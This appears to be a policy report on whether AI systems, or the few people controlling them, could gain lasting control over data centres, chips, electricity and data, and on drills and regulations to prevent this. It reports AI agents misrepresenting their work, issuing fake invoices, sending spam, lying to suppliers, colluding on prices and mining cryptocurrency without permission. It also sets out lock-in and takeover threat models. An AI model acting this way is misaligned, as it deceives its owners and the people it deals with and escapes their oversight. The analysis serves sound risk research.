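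Firms may let AI systems act without human approval to save their staff work, as well as to keep up with competitors. Google's data centres made this change quickly. In 2016 Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, which operators checked and carried out. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) reports that the operators had learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could save as much energy without the manual work, and within two years it was adjusting the equipment itself.

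The best evidence that people approve by habit comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, along with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

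Skill can also fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop, and nobody has run a comparable study on people who operate data centres.

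In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect a similar sequence in markets. Agents first help people with particular tasks, then take those tasks over, and finally companies reorganise their work around what agents can do. That last change is probably the hardest to reverse, because a company that has rebuilt its purchasing around agents that run thousands of negotiations at once has no human process to return to, and a market designed for agents from the start would never have had one.

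This can happen even if the agents are no better than people. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will also delegate decisions to an agent that makes them equally well, or somewhat worse, if it saves enough effort.

### What an owner needs to stay in charge

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent may want something different from what the principal wants, and usually knows more about its own actions than the principal does. To stay in charge, the principal needs information about the agent's decisions, an alternative to the agent, and the ability to dismiss it.

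An owner with more complicated wishes needs more information. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the neighbours. Cooling a data centre is like selling a house, since the owner wants to use little energy without overheating the chips, and can measure both. Dividing scarce chips among customers is more like buying a house, since the owner may care about price, reliability, long-term relationships and the law, and might not be able to say exactly how to weigh them.

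An owner with too many decisions to check could use another AI system to check them, but the checker may miss the same things. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge built to assess whether AI agents had completed freelance projects to a professional standard. The judge had matched human judges on older models, but it passed 17.9% of the work by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3%. For another new model, the AI judge passed 18.8% and human judges passed 8.3%.

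One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a checker could go wrong. The client had asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude, so the agent used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still bad at using professional software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order. An owner who relied on it could probably tell which of two AI managers was better, but could be badly wrong about whether either was good enough.

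The worse an owner's alternatives to an AI system, the more bad management the owner will put up with. Suppose a system that buys electricity for a group of data centres begins to favour certain sellers, which costs the owner $10 million a year. If the owner has kept a trained purchasing team, replacing the system might cost $2 million, which the owner would recover in less than three months. If the team has gone, replacing the system might mean six months of mistakes at $5 million a month, or $30 million in total. That is as much as the owner would lose in three years by keeping the system, so the owner might reasonably keep it, despite having the same legal right to replace it in both cases.

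The ability to dismiss a system also depends on acting in time. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. Knight had the right to switch the software off at any moment, but its engineers didn't know which part had failed, and one of their fixes made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The software had no aims of its own, yet Knight couldn't stop it until most of the damage was done.

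### Where AI already operates data centres and grids

Google has published some of the most detailed results from its own data centres. *AlphaEvolve* (DeepMind, 2025) describes an AI system that writes and improves computer programs, one of which helps schedule Google's computing jobs. *Autopilot* (Rzadca and colleagues, 2020) describes software that decides how much computing capacity each job gets. The midwestern American grid operator MISO has tested software called SUGAR on its grid-connection studies, and the retailer Walmart has let a chatbot negotiate with some of its suppliers.

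| Task | What the software decides | What people still decide | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling at Google | How to fit jobs onto machines, using a rule that AI wrote | Engineers tested the rule and chose to adopt it | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Cloud provisioning at Google | How much memory and processing each job may use | Teams can set the limits themselves | Jobs leave 23% of their reserved capacity unused, against 46% when people set the limits |
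| Cooling at Google | Equipment settings, every five minutes | Operators set safe limits and can take over at any time | About 30% less energy for cooling |
| Grid planning at MISO | Which grid upgrades new power plants would require | Engineers review the results, and MISO decides on the connection | Took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years |
| Grid dispatch in Texas | How much each plant generates, every five minutes | Regulators approve the rules, and control-room staff can intervene | No separate figure for AI |
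| Purchasing at Walmart | Which terms to offer a supplier | Managers set the limits | Reached agreement with 64% of suppliers in a pilot and saved about 1.5% |

The companies that run or sell these systems reported most of the gains themselves, and the figures are from 2025 or earlier. Even so, some of the gains are substantial. Google's compute was equal to about five million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, so recovering 0.7% of it would free up the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s.

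The scheduling rule gives AI very little control, however. AlphaEvolve proposed a short piece of code that engineers can read, and the code works the same way until someone changes it. If Google's engineers stopped trusting the rule, they could go back to the old one and lose the 0.7% of computing capacity that the new one recovers.

Google went further towards depending on its Autopilot software. Teams were slow to adopt it, so the company showed them what Autopilot would recommend for their jobs and then moved some kinds of jobs over automatically. By 2020 it managed jobs that accounted for more than 48% of the computing resources Google used. Teams could still opt out, but for many jobs the software now made decisions by default that people used to make.

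Grid dispatch is the most advanced case, although the software is mostly conventional optimisation rather than modern AI. Operators could not work out the cheapest safe output for hundreds of power plants every five minutes by hand, so they have depended completely on software for this calculation for years, without losing control of the grid. The rules are public, generators and regulators argue over them, and engineers can recalculate any result that looks wrong. If a grid operator replaced the software with an AI system whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct, it would be just as dependent as before but would know far less about how the results were produced.

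### Tests of AI agents in business

All of these systems do a narrow job that people defined. An AI system that managed a data centre company would also have to choose suppliers, set prices and handle people who tried to cheat it. Researchers have tested how well AI agents do these tasks, usually in much smaller businesses.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase the agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, then gave it newer models, better records of its costs and a web browser. They also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and after that it rarely lost money in any week.

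Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

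People kept firm control of the shop. The agent had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase. When employees convinced the agent that one of them had won an election for chief executive, the project's staff put the AI chief executive back in charge. But employees grew tired of testing the agent, and an AI-run business in the office came to seem normal. The same loss of attention would be more serious in a company that depended on its agent.

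More recent tests give agents more freedom. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses, whose products included funeral programmes and calls with an actor playing Santa. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that no human help was allowed. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

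The ranking is a weak measure of business skill. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon came last. It also did some tasks that the others passed to a person, and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. The test lasted just over three days, a short time for any new business to find customers.

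Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) included the cost of running the models. Seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had used about $2,800 of computing, or roughly $133 per agent per day. An agent would have had to earn more than that to cover its own computing. One agent sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided them. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and sent them spam.

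Agents do better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, with suppliers who may overcharge and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best average result, ending the simulated year with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to match the human estimate.

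Agents could also earn money by doing paid work, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether they can. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans and animated adverts, with a median price of $200. Human experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index began in 2025, the best agent's work met this standard on only 2.5% of projects. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83%, according to Scale Labs.

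The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is a large part of running a business. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. Agents are improving fast at individual projects, but an agent that can do a fifth of freelance projects and loses money on a funeral-programme business is not close to running a cloud company alone.

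Even so, some agents already try to control other businesses in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in what it called "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that other models coordinated prices by email, and that the model that proposed a minimum price soon undercut it.

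A cloud company's purchasing agent could use the same tactic with memory chips, and its owner might be pleased at first. But the agent in these simulations is told that only its final bank balance matters, and businesses often raise profits by making competitors dependent on them. The results show that an agent can choose to control a supply chain as a means to a goal somebody gave it, but they include no case of an agent using that control against its owner.

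### Telling automation from lost control

An agent can also use its inputs for something nobody chose. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, reports that an agent in training used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The researchers found out, so they still had the information they needed to stay in charge.

The owners of the systems in data centres and grids can all still overrule them. Google's operators can take over the cooling, and its engineers can replace the scheduling rule. Knight Capital lost effective control of its software, but for less than an hour. The medical studies suggest that people can start approving out of habit and lose skill, so an owner could lose the ability to overrule a system without noticing.

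Of the owners, AI developers are probably the closest to depending on AI. If AI makes their staff about 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff have informally estimated, a developer that stopped using it would work at about a twelfth of its usual pace while its competitors kept theirs. It would still have the right to stop, but doing so might put it out of business. For now, a developer that distrusts one model can fall back on an older model or a competitor's, which is much less disruptive than doing without AI.

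Owners often can't tell from ordinary records how much control has shifted to an AI system. Suppose a grid engineer approves 995 of every 1,000 AI recommendations. The recommendations might be excellent, or the engineer might have stopped reading them. The grid operator could find out by slipping in 20 recommendations that are wrong but harmless if approved. Rejecting only two of them, rather than 18, would show that the engineer is approving by habit instead of checking.

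Owners can test whether they still have an alternative to the AI by switching it off for a while. If a data centre's cooling would draw 10 megawatts without AI and draws 7 with it, a week without AI would use about 504,000 extra kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents each, these would cost about $30,000, a trivial sum for a site that cost billions to build. If operators run the cooling safely and the only loss is the extra energy, the AI has merely automated their work. If they cannot keep the chips cool, or nobody dares to switch the AI off, the owner has lost a real alternative. Repeating the test each year would show whether recovery was taking longer.

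An AI developer would lose more output from the same drill, but not a prohibitive amount. If AI makes its staff 12 times as productive, working without it for one day every quarter would reduce a year's output by about 1.5%. The company would learn which tasks nobody could do any more, and it could train people for the most important ones.

An owner could test whether it can dismiss an agent by withdrawing all of the agent's passwords and payment rights, then checking whether any of its orders still go through. The agent could still affect the business if it had set up accounts the owner didn't know about or signed long contracts in the owner's name. To detect gradual drift in the agent's choices, an auditor should compare them with those of another company's model, because two versions of the same model might favour the same suppliers.

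Drills at individual companies would miss their shared dependence on the same backup. Ten data centre owners might each pass by switching to the same backup model, but its developer might not have enough compute to serve all ten at once. Finding this out would require a joint exercise. North American grid operators and utilities already hold a joint exercise called GridEx every two years to practise responding to cyberattacks and physical attacks on the grid. They could add a scenario in which an AI system that many of them use has to be shut off for a week.

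## Could control of the inputs be taken back?

A company that fails such a drill can usually hire people and train them again. After lock-in, people who had lost their say over chips, electricity or data would have no way to get it back.

### Five ways control could become permanent

Stead and Hobbs list five mechanisms that could entrench power gained through AI, and each could apply to at least one of the inputs.

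The first is called unitary leadership. Today, a chief executive who wanted to cut a newspaper off from the company's cloud would need engineers and lawyers to cooperate and the board not to object. If AI systems loyal to the chief executive ran the company, one instruction to the software that allocates computing would be enough. Colleagues who could once have refused to help, or removed the chief executive, could no longer prevent it.

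People have kept some influence because employers, armies and shops needed them, and they could lose it as machines replace them. Once robots can repair turbines and power lines, a strike can no longer cut off the electricity. If most of that electricity goes to automated firms, a boycott by households would hardly hurt the supplier either.

Even when staff and customers cannot remove a leader, rivals often can. Entrenched superiority means that a lead in AI keeps reinforcing itself, so no rival gets close enough to displace the leader. A company with such a lead could use its AI to design better chips, earn more from them, and reserve the next few years' supply of memory and chip packaging before anyone else could bid.

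Values lock-in removes another common source of change, which is that leaders die and their successors think differently. Of the three inputs, data matters most for this kind of lock-in. If a developer's models write the training data for its next models and also check the results, the first models' values could pass to every later generation, long after the people who chose those values are gone.

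The last mechanism is technological dependency, where a society cannot function without a system or has no alternative to it. Suppose a grid operator balances supply and demand with AI that runs in a large data centre. If the data centre's owner defies the government, the operator cannot cut off the site's power without also losing the software that balances the grid.

Each mechanism blocks a different way of taking back control: a mutiny, a strike, a rival, a change of mind or another supplier. Any one of these might be enough, so complete lock-in would require blocking them all. But a ruler would not have to do so all at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", where a government makes itself secure for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40.

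A ruler's chance of keeping power indefinitely depends on whether the risk of losing it keeps falling. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing power in every period has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, the chance of never losing power is about 90%.

### Could AI enforce a goal for millions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked how long an institution could last if AI systems did all its work. They concluded that such an institution could probably pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They mostly assessed whether this is feasible and said little about how likely anyone is to do it.

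The institution would first have to remember its goal exactly. Computers occasionally flip a stored bit by accident, but they can use extra copies to correct the error. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a co-author calculated how many copies a petabyte of data would need. With a typical error rate for computer memory, a single bit has a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. If the computer keeps three copies of each bit and resets them daily to the majority value, about a million errors would still remain. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance of no errors. The institution would also keep its records in several places, so that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

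The institution would then have to keep the same goal. An AI system that learns from experience might slowly change its values, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal in an AI judge that never accumulates experience. For example, the goal might be that one company always gets first choice of new chips. If a dispute arose over a kind of chip nobody had imagined, the institution could start fresh copies of the original judge, explain the dispute to each in a different way, and compare their answers. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

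Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from stopping it. It could replace the whole population with loyal AI systems or, less drastically, have a loyal AI system watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting hardware that probably matches a human brain cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices. Watching 8 billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, which a world government could afford.

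There aren't enough chips for this yet. The world's AI compute at the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million Nvidia H100s, enough for roughly one such watcher per thousand people. Much less surveillance might be enough, though, since the institution would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into space.

### Conditions and objections

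The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and that people can align it with a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that already dominated the world would find alignment easier than today's developers do, because it could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked. If nobody solves alignment, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so failure would not bring back ordinary politics.

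They are least sure that AI systems would keep the same values. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this too. His 2022 review of a book by MacAskill, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values. Hanson also writes that software "consistently rots", even though it does not age.

Firms and cities are weak evidence here because they are made of people and have never been able to restore their founders from saved copies. Software is a better comparison, because old programs stop working when everything around them changes. An AI judge left unchanged since 2040 might likewise understand little about disputes in 2400. The institution could respond by halting technological progress, but only if it had no competitors that could overtake it.

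In the discussion of the paper, a reader raised the related problem that an AI system might find an argument that convinces every copy of it, because they all share the same flaw in their reasoning. It would be hard to design a filter that caught such arguments in advance. The author replied that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative" and forbid nearly all its systems to think about ethics or philosophy, but said this seemed like a bad idea. Such a ban would probably work for an institution with a simple goal, such as keeping one family in power, but it would ruin one that hoped to learn what was right.

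Researchers disagree about how much difference a ruler's death makes. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, rulers usually lose power for other reasons, and an immortal one would still face coups, revolts and foreign armies.

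The hardest condition for lock-in to meet is uncontested military and economic dominance. The same author accepted in the discussion that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. But the powers might agree to a shared institution that none of them could later leave, or might each become stable because defence had become much easier than attack. Several independent owners of compute would therefore make lock-in harder without ruling it out.

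### Why chips are easier to take back than models

AI systems that judge, watch people or fight would all need chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than other parts of AI. Large clusters are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical, so suppliers can withhold them. Computing power is also easy to measure, and several key steps in making chips depend on only a few companies. Governments can therefore see who is developing advanced AI and influence what gets built. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues for starting with compute mainly because governing it is feasible.

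A data centre cannot move or hide, and it needs a constant supply of electricity and occasional new parts. These properties also help people who want to take it back.

| Action against a data centre | How soon it works | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect it from the grid | Minutes | Backup generators or a power plant on the site |
| Stop its gas deliveries | Days | Stored fuel, or solar panels with batteries |
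| Refuse to sell it new chips | One to two years, as its share of the world's compute shrinks | Another supplier |
| Withhold spare parts | Several years, as its chips fail | A large stock of parts, or automated factories |

The slower actions would not stop a coup, which might need the existing chips for only a few weeks. They would work better against a company that was gradually becoming dominant, because if it could not buy new chips, its share of the growing total would fall quickly.

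Unlike chips and electricity, data and trained models can be copied by anyone with access to them. Nobody can reliably recall a model once copies are running on thousands of rented machines. But a single leak could also end a monopoly on a model. Someone who gained lasting control of AI by controlling an input would therefore more likely do it through chips or electricity than through data.

### The American rule on remote access

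The United States is already testing how far its control of chips extends. Its export rules used to focus on where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close that gap.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement can still apply after a chip's first sale. If a data centre in a third country later wants to provide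 "significant" compute to such companies, it may need a licence even if it had no part in the original purchase.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed. That is about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly a megawatt and fit in part of an ordinary building. OpenAI's site at Abilene has more than a thousand times as much compute, and inspectors could find it in a satellite photograph. Regulators cannot rely on seeing a data centre as small as the limit, so they have to rely on sellers and operators knowing who their customers are.

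The rule adds together the compute of data centres that share work and data over a network, so twenty unconnected sites could each stay just below the limit and together provide about 15,000 H100s. A developer would struggle to train one large model on them, but could use them to run many copies of an existing one.

Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those that miss the deadline could lose their supply of new chips but keep running their old ones. In May, BIS guidance had allowed legitimate operators to keep using and servicing chips they had already installed. The government has so far chosen this slower way to put pressure on data centres, but it could go further by restricting repairs.

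### The same choke points would serve a captor

The tools that help a regulator take back control would also help someone who had seized it to keep it. To stop rivals from building their own AI, a ruler could find their data centres by the electricity they used, measure how much compute each had, and tell a few suppliers not to sell them more. The policing that Finnveden and colleagues say a dominant institution would need is much easier if every large cluster is visible and every new chip comes from the same few companies. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that governing compute could introduce new risks to society.

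BIS put the November rule into force four days after announcing it, though the public has until January to comment. A regulator may need to move that fast in an emergency, but a government could also move that fast to punish a critic.

The rule also favours American companies abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes that it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one. The United States wants to keep chips away from China, but the exemption could also leave more of the world's compute with American owners.

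Choke points are safest when independent parties hold them. Someone who had captured the inputs and wanted new leading-edge chips would need the cooperation of ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, a memory maker and a chip designer. If each independently had a 70% chance of cooperating, the chance that all four would is only 24%. But an opponent who wanted to build a rival data centre would need the same four. When several companies can each refuse, it is hard for anyone to add compute, which favours whoever already has it.

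American policy has at least been reversible so far. The Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. The November rule formally repealed most of them.

### Breaking up companies and building public compute

Most proposals to prevent lock-in would give somebody new powers. In his book, MacAskill argues that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. He suggests, for example, international rules to prevent any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law limits companies. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself bring about lock-in, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

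Competition authorities could separate cloud companies from AI developers, so that Google, for instance, could not own both its data centres and Gemini. This would stop a company from entrenching its lead by giving its own models first choice of its chips. It would do less to reduce dependence on the cloud companies, which would still own as many chips as before. A separated developer would also lose the savings from designing chips and models together, and might fall behind a foreign rival that still had those savings.

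Antitrust cases are also slow. The American government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and broke it up in 1984, about nine years later. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow nearly 4,000-fold during a case that long. Authorities could act faster by blocking mergers or by making cloud companies offer rival developers the same terms they give their own.

Public compute would reduce dependency more directly. A government that owned a data centre could keep hospitals and courts running if a private provider cut them off, and could rent chips to universities and small companies. A site a tenth the size of Abilene would cost about $3 billion at Abilene's prices. Unless the government kept buying chips, the site's share of the world's compute would soon shrink. That might not matter for court records, which need a fairly constant amount of computing, but it would matter for anyone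 trying to compete with a leading developer.

Public ownership could also give a single leader more power. A president with a large government data centre would have AI workers that no company could withdraw. Dividing control of public compute among separate agencies, courts and universities would make it less efficient but harder for one person to use against the rest.

### Spreading data centres and checking buyers

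Several democracies could share the largest data centres, so that no single government could seize them all. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any one actor building it alone. If five countries each held a fifth of the coalition's chips, a leader who took over one country would still face four others that together had four times as much compute. This would weaken both unitary leadership and entrenched superiority.

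The coalition would work only if each member really controlled the chips on its territory. A data centre in France gives France little protection if its American owner can shut it down remotely or if it needs an American licence for every replacement chip. The coalition could also become the dominant institution its members wanted to prevent, at least in the view of the countries left outside.

Spreading data centres also makes them harder to shut down. If opponents of a misaligned AI system had a 90% chance of disabling each site it ran on, they would have a 59% chance of disabling all the sites if there were five, but only a 0.5% chance if there were fifty. Shared control would therefore need a shared procedure for switching everything off, which would itself be worth capturing.

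Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, as banks do. This would make it harder for a company, a government agency or an AI agent to build a decisive lead in secret. American rules already require some checks. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a rule from January 2026 that lets exporters apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China if they meet conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

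The name on an account does not always show who makes the decisions. An AI agent could rent chips through a company whose human owner approved whatever the agent suggested. Even if AI systems had property rights, someone would still need to trace who controlled them. Checks thorough enough to show who is in control would create a detailed record of who uses compute and for what, which a government could use to deny its critics access. They would also cost a small cloud company more per customer than a large one, which might strengthen the largest providers. Limiting them to big purchases would reduce both problems, but buyers could then more easily avoid the checks by splitting an order among several sellers.

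### Separate markets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on how AI agents trade. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another, and permeability as how much that economy and the human economy can affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, highly permeable sandbox economy to develop unless people deliberately design something else.

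One way to make the sandbox less permeable would be to give agents their own currency and have people oversee its exchange for ordinary money or a compute budget. An agent that cornered a market inside the sandbox could then pile up credits, but could not use them to buy the world's spare chips overnight. This would slow the step from success in trading to control of the inputs, making it harder for an agent to entrench its superiority. It would also contain accidents. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have made American share prices collapse within minutes.

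Another proposal is to use auctions to divide scarce resources fairly among agents. How fair an auction is depends on the bidders' budgets. If a thousand users each receive 100 credits to bid for chip time, the bids mostly reflect how much each user wants it. If users can also buy credits, a company that spends a thousand times as much as a household can outbid it every time, and the compute goes to the richest bidders. Even with equal budgets, users with better agents would win more.

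A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The more the exchange lets through, the less it protects, and whoever runs it controls a new choke point. Companies would also profit by letting their agents trade outside the sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single actor controls how permeable the sandbox is, so many companies and governments would have to agree on the limits. The proposal may be most practical where one regulator already oversees a market, such as wholesale electricity, and can stop agents from trading without limits.

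### Evidence that reversal is still possible

A legal right to replace a provider is weak evidence that anyone could do it. It would be more convincing if a country moved its hospital records, payments and grid control to other providers for a week and kept them running. Whether this is possible depends partly on the provider's share of compute. Suppose that a fifth of its chips run essential services and that nobody has spare capacity. The others would have to give up this share of their own compute:

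0.2 × provider's share ÷ (1 − provider's share)

| Provider's share of all compute | Share of everyone else's compute needed to replace its essential services |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% |

Replacing a provider that controls a quarter of the compute would be a nuisance, while replacing one that controls 80% would halt most other work. If the provider controlled more than about 83%, the remaining chips would not be enough to replace it. A country could make replacement easier by keeping reserve capacity, or by deciding in advance which uses of AI to switch off first.

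The test should include the authorities that would have to give the order. If the courts, the police and the grid operator all use the same provider, they might be unable to work once they cut it off. An exercise could start by disconnecting them from the provider, then check whether they can still issue an order and get somebody to carry it out at the site. Protests against data centres do not test this, because most take place before the data centres are built.

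Real orders against unwilling companies would be better evidence than exercises. By June 2027, Amazon and Microsoft have to make it easier for European customers to leave their clouds, and researchers could then measure how long a hospital or bank takes to move and how much it costs. After the February deadline in the American chip rule, researchers can see whether data centres abroad apply for licences, drop their Chinese customers or ignore the rule. Compliance would show that a government can still control how companies use chips it does not own, but not that anyone could make the American government give up that control.

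## How research on power concentration assesses these scenarios

A government deciding whether to pay for drills and reserve data centres would want to know how likely AI systems, or a few people using them, are to gain lasting control of compute, electricity and data. No published survey or forecast appears to give that probability. The closest surveys cover power concentration in general, or how many actors will be able to build the best AI.

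### The nearest published probabilities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to assessing these scenarios. Between September and November 2025, the researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". They defined this as AI concentrating power and resources in "certain entities or groups", especially those that own powerful AI or have access to it. Experts who knew the subject gave a probability for each of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%.

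On average they gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. The 95% confidence interval for the first average is 12.1% to 24.8%, but individual experts' estimates varied much more widely. Almost a quarter of the whole panel put power centralisation among their top three concerns, making it second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

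However, "catastrophic" could mean something much milder than lock-in. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output of about $110 trillion. If a cloud company overcharged its customers by $25 billion a year for just over four years, an expert could have counted that as catastrophic, even though courts and voters could still have stopped it. The 18% doesn't show how many experts were thinking of a case like this and how many of a dictatorship.

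Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their survey. They chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists who volunteer may worry more than their colleagues. They also point out that there are no historical cases for calibrating a probability of power centralisation.

The survey gives only limited evidence about how much the risks could be reduced. Experts thought practical measures would cut the risk from competition between AI developers by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

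Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The survey drew 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked, "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a slider that ran from two or three actors able to build frontier systems to dozens. About 46% chose the concentrated side and 54% the diffused side, with only 10% near the middle.

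The 46% is the share of respondents who leaned toward expecting concentration, not the probability that it will happen, and those respondents may have been far from certain. The result also depends on who answered. Of the respondents who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with about 57% of those aged 35 to 64.

Brandt and Segal also report, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that 75% of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage relative to states. Almost 70% expected "frontier AI labs and large technology firms" to gain the most. That option combines companies that build models with companies that own the chips, so the answers can't show which of them respondents expected to end up in charge. The other listed options were armed groups, civil society and criminal networks, so anyone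 who expected AI systems themselves to gain the most had to choose "other" and write it in.

Forecasters have also estimated the likelihood of some steps towards concentration. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus that gave a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal AI weapon by 2030. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the wording of the question made a large difference. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about automating all human occupations, they gave 2116 as the date for a 50% chance.

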